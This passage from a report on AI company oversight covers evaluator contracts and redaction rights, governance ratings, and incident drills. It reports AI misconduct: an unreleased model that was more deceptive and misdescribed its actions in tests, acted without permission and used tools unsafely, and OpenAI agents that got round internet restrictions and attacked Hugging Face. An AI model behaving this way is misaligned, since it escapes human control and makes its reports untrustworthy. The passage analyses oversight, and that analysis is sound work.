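The contract should list the kinds of information the company can remove. "Customer data" is a narrow category that an outsider can understand, while "non-public information" covers almost everything an embedded evaluator sees. Like Apollo's contract, it should also bar the company from removing a finding because it is unfavourable. It should set a deadline for the company's requests so that the company can't delay the report until after a launch.

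The evaluator also needs the right to disclose that findings were redacted, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency". Suppose a report finds ten weaknesses and the company removes the three worst because attackers could use them. If the evaluator can't say that three serious findings are missing, readers see only seven small problems and may think the system is fairly safe.

METR's reports show how to use this right. METR opens each one by stating whether the company made redactions and whether any important conclusion depends on them. For its November assessment, METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also judged the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them.

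METR published its unwelcome view that Anthropic's July models might have crossed the automated-research threshold, even though Anthropic had broad redaction rights. If a contract protects a watchdog's right to publish its conclusions, the company may be unable to suppress them even when it can redact the evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that other experts need to see and debate the evidence about risk, not only the auditors' verdicts. In her view, the science of losing control over AI is too young for auditors to "verify" safety the way they verify financial accounts. Companies don't make standard claims about risk that someone could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

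Her argument is stronger for broad judgements than for specific ones. If an evaluator reports that a monitoring system had a hole and the company has closed it, most readers can accept this without seeing the code. The November assessment was a broad judgement, in which METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but the redactions prevent them from examining it.

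A rule against publishing anything about internal models is more restrictive than a redaction. Transluce accepted such a rule from OpenAI, so its public report will cover only released models. Under the same rule, investigators could not have told the public what OpenAI's unreleased model did to Hugging Face. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A contract that includes such a rule should set an end date for it, such as the model's release or six months after the assessment, whichever comes first.

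A company may also need time to repair a weakness before attackers hear about it. The contract should set how long publication will be delayed for this, and 90 days would usually be enough. If the company needs longer, the evaluator should be able to say that an unrepaired weakness exists without describing it.

#### Disputes and withdrawal

If a watchdog and the company disagree about access or redactions, someone other than the managers under review should decide. Transluce takes disputes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee if the normal route fails. A council could do the same job at another company, as long as it has the power to order the release of a document.

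The contract also has to cover what happens if either side leaves early. In METR's industry-wide pilot, a company could withdraw without METR disclosing it. That probably made it easier to recruit four companies for a first attempt, but it lets a company leave without public notice as soon as the evaluator finds a problem. Transluce's announcement describes how disputes proceed but does not mention what happens if OpenAI ends the pilot early.

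A good termination clause would let the evaluator announce when the work ended, who ended it and why, and publish its findings so far under the usual redaction rules. It should also let the evaluator keep its notes long enough to do this. The same rights should apply if the evaluator leaves because its access is too poor to support a conclusion. Otherwise the company can keep advertising an assessment that the evaluator has abandoned.

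### The case for secrecy

Companies have serious reasons to keep some of this information private. Anthropic says that some of what evaluators see could help malicious people, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Customers have not agreed to let strangers read their conversations. CNA reports that AI companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. An evaluator who works at two companies in the same year would know things about each that are valuable to the other.

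These worries justify limits on copying or removing information, but usually not on seeing it. A company can let an evaluator read training code on a device that stays in the building. It can replace customers' names with random labels before anyone reads their conversations. The evaluator can often describe a risk without revealing details of the model's architecture.

Company-owned devices may record every file an evaluator opens and every search they make. Managers could use these records to work out what the evaluator suspects and prepare an explanation in advance. The security team needs the records in case of a leak, but the contract should bar it from sharing them with the team under review.

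Evaluators can also limit who knows a secret within their own organisation. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which company made it and can read its answers. Everyone refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". METR also restricts logins to approved devices, checks new employees' backgrounds, and has them practise keeping secrets under mock questioning. It logs slips and near misses.

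These measures are sensible, though a small new auditor would find them expensive to copy. They also keep useful information from the public. METR tells its staff not to use private knowledge when commenting on AI companies. An employee who has seen two companies' safeguards and knows that one is much worse can't tell a journalist, and can disclose it only through METR's official reports. METR's policy even lists confirming that METR lacks access to something as an easy mistake, because it reveals what METR does have. An explicit right for evaluators to describe the limits of their access is therefore more valuable, because without one a careful evaluator will say nothing.

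Small teams that keep separate secrets may also miss a fault that several companies share. If two METR teams find the same fault at different companies, neither may know about the other's finding. At least one senior person should have access to every team's findings, and the contract with each company should allow this. That person could then warn all the companies about the fault without saying where it first appeared.

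## How to tell whether the structure works

The best evidence that an oversight structure works is what happened when someone objected, because a company can appoint a safety officer, form a council and bring in an outside evaluator and still launch every model on schedule. Outsiders rarely see what happens after an objection, so they usually have to start with published ratings, which mostly measure other things.

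### What the ratings measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at SaferAI first published in December 2025, graded the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The criteria come largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the work. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, with 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the respective groups. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

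A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. The researchers' plausible explanation is that risk officers, board committees and auditors have existed elsewhere for decades, so AI companies need only adopt them.

Each criterion gets one of seven marks, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. "We may" earns less than "we will". G42 shows how the marking works. It got 25% for a risk officer, because its framework mentions several posts that resemble one without clearly giving the job to anybody. It got 90% for a management risk committee, because the framework names a governance board and lists its four members. The same board earned only 50% as a body that challenges management, since the researchers thought it plausible, but not certain, that the board does this. (SaferAI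 helped write G42's framework, which the researchers disclose. G42 came second on governance.)

These marks are based on documents. OpenAI scored 0% for internal audit because its framework doesn't mention it, but the company may still carry out internal audits. Google DeepMind lost marks when a new version of its framework replaced the names of three councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", although the councils may have carried on as before. Documents can also make a company's practices look better than they are. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of such results.

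The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. Seven experts graded nine companies in July, using public information and a survey that five companies answered. The governance grade has four indicators, one on the company's legal structure and three on whistleblowing, so readers can learn little from it about who can stop a launch.

| Company | SaferAI governance score | Future of Life Institute governance grade |
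|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B |
| G42 | 38% | Not graded |
| OpenAI | 35% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Meta | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- |

Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. xAI scores higher than Google DeepMind in one column but fails in the other, which is a good reason not to quote either rating as a company's "safety score".

The index's written recommendations are more useful than its letter grades because a company director could raise them at the next board meeting. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

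Both ratings are also getting old. SaferAI graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic later rewrote to drop the implied promise to pause. SaferAI did update its online ratings in July 2026, however. The index uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in early December it was still the latest edition on the Future of Life Institute's website. Neither group can verify most of what companies claim.

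### Four signs in a company's conduct

A board member can ask for every record in the table below, and a regulator may be able to demand them. A journalist will usually see only launch dates and watchdogs' reports, but can ask how many releases the council delayed last year.

| Sign | Record that would show it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody stopped or delayed a release | A dated decision with the model version, the failed test and the name of whoever decided | The model may have been late anyway |
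| Staff fixed audit findings on time | The list of findings with their original due dates, and the auditor's own check of each repair | Staff may fix the easy ones and postpone the serious ones |
| The officer's dissent reached the board | The officer's own memo, in the minutes of a meeting before the launch | Directors may have seen only a summary |
| An evaluator published something unwelcome and came back | The critical report, and a later agreement with at least as much access | The evaluator may have returned to a narrower job |

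A council may be effective even if it has never stopped a release. If 5% of proposed releases have a fatal flaw, even a perfect council has a 36% chance of finding nothing to stop among its first 20 (0.95 to the 20th power). The chance falls to about 5% after 60 releases, which would take five years at a dozen major releases a year.

A director can learn much sooner from smaller interventions than from refusals. If a quarter of releases need some repair before launch, a council that catches these has only a 0.3% chance of reviewing 20 releases without imposing a condition. The director should therefore count conditions and short delays as well as refusals, and be suspicious if there are none.

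METR's return to Anthropic in 2026 is the best public example of an evaluator coming back. The officer's dissent is the hardest sign to observe from outside, and it also matters which directors receive it. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company it controls.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI publicly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. It had planned to release the model in October to do complex work with little supervision. This should be a strong example of a developer stopping a release.

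The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests inaccurately described what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. It had improved in one respect, giving up less often on hard tasks, but a model that persists may also be readier to push past its limits.

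According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Journal's report did not identify.

It is much less clear who decided to cancel the launch. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers flagged the behaviour and that OpenAI then abandoned the launch. These press accounts quote Jain's explanation but do not name the person or body that made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it, the board's committee may have insisted on it, or the chief executive may have decided before either met.

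The decision still counts in OpenAI's favour, because it gave up a flagship product the day before its annual developer conference. But OpenAI had also just paused much of its work on its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions, and its safety record was under heavy scrutiny. Without those pressures, the same test results might not have stopped a launch.

A director could learn much more from the date of the failed tests, the advisory group's written recommendation and the date of the leaders' decision. The director could also ask whether staff kept using the model internally, since shelving a public release doesn't stop internal use.

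OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Seven weeks may have been long enough to fix the problems. The obvious check is whether the new model passed the two evaluations on which the old one had done worse, but outsiders can't do this without knowing which two they were.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's consumer protection law by knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

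Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had allegedly used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI's public safety promises were deceptive. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

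The California attorney general's office claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) also cites a complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

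OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would continue to work constructively with the attorney general.

His point about other labs is partly right. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that other AI firms have also disclosed breakouts by their agents. But OpenAI could still have handled a shared problem badly, and he doesn't answer the charge that its assurances were false. The independent report can't settle the matter either, because OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the quality of its safeguards from their review.

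The figure of 80 is weaker evidence than it looks, because closer monitoring finds more incidents and outsiders don't know how many test runs produced the 80. Records of who discovered each incident and how long the company took to disclose it would be more informative. According to CNA, AI firms often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents even when it is unsure of their significance. If the framework works, the delay should shrink.

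The attorney general's office also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If staff missed the signs, the company needs better monitoring, but if someone saw them and carried on, it needs an officer with the power to stop a test. The alert logs and the messages that followed each alert would show which happened.

The allegation about culture is the hardest to prove or refute. A court could look at what happened to employees' warnings and to the employees who gave them. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers may come up.

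### A drill for the council

A council can use drills to test its procedures before an accident. Nvidia's framework promises regular safety drills, which helped earn it a 75% score from SaferAI for its plans to escalate problems.

In a hypothetical drill at 4 p.m. on a Thursday, the head of internal audit plants an alert that an agent in a training run has used a password without permission. The run is a small copy made for the drill, so stopping it does little harm. One director and the head of security know that it is a drill. Everyone else knows that the company holds drills but not when, and has to treat the alert as real until the head of internal audit ends the exercise.

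| Deadline after the alert | Who must act | What they must do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Engineer on duty | Save the logs and phone the safety officer | 9 minutes |
| 30 minutes | AI safety officer | Order the run to stop | 24 minutes |
| 60 minutes | Engineer on duty | Stop the run and block the password | **95 minutes** |
| 4 hours | Systemic-risk analyst | Send the council a range for the possible harm, with the main unknowns | 3 hours |
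| 6 hours | AI safety officer | Send the board's safety committee an account in the officer's own words | 5 hours |
| 24 hours | Safety council | Meet, and record each member's vote on restarting | 20 hours |
| 48 hours | Ethics auditor | Check that the draft notice to affected users is accurate | 30 hours |
| 48 hours | Third-party watchdog | Compare the logs with the officer's account | 44 hours |
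| 72 hours | Legal staff | Finish a report to the state authorities, without sending it | 60 hours |

To pass the drill, the company must stop the run within an hour, get the officer's account to the directors unaltered, and meet at least seven of the nine deadlines. Here it meets eight deadlines but fails because it doesn't stop the run in time. The engineer had no permission to stop it, and the research lead, who did, was on a plane. The company should give that permission to whoever is on duty and repeat the drill within a month, using a different warning.

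The times in this drill are invented. In a real case on 20 September, an OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. That response would fail this drill, although OpenAI's staff had to make sense of a real event. A company should base its own deadline on how much damage an agent could do within it.

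A second drill can test whether council members read their papers. The head of internal audit inserts a fictitious failed test result on page 60 of a release file, notes who asks about it, and removes it before the vote. If nobody asks, the council's voting rule offers little protection against an unsafe release.

Drills show whether people can act, but not whether they would be willing to when a real launch is at stake. A board has to look at real decisions to judge that.

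### How each role fails

An AI safety officer without a veto may object for a while, but soon starts approving releases with conditions attached. The early sign of trouble is a condition that falls due after launch. If the officer attached 15 conditions to six releases last year, and 11 were still unmet on launch day, the officer was mostly recording risks that the company had already decided to take. Directors should ask when the officer last changed a launch date, and give the post a veto if nobody can recall an instance.

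If the systemic-risk analyst's estimates always pass, the models may be safe. It is more worrying if the estimates cluster just below the limit, for example if ten in a row fall between $4 million and $5 million when the limit is $5 million. Earlier drafts will help explain why. Honest corrections should raise an estimate about as often as they lower it, so eight in a row would all lower it by chance only about once in 256 times. The board should then have someone outside the analyst's team redo one estimate from scratch.

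An auditor who checks only documents reports missing signatures and out-of-date templates. A sign of this is that no finding ever contradicts what a manager said, because the auditor has not compared it with a log or an interview. A director can pick one control, such as the block on unapproved access to a model, and ask the auditor to try to bypass it.

A watchdog that never disagrees with the company is hard to judge, because a careful company should get good reports. Its requests are a better guide than its conclusions. If it asked for 40 documents in its first review and six in its third, it has probably begun to trust the company or stopped asking for documents it expects to be refused. The council should also ask what evidence would have led the watchdog to the opposite conclusion. If the watchdog can't answer, the council should commission the next review from somebody else.
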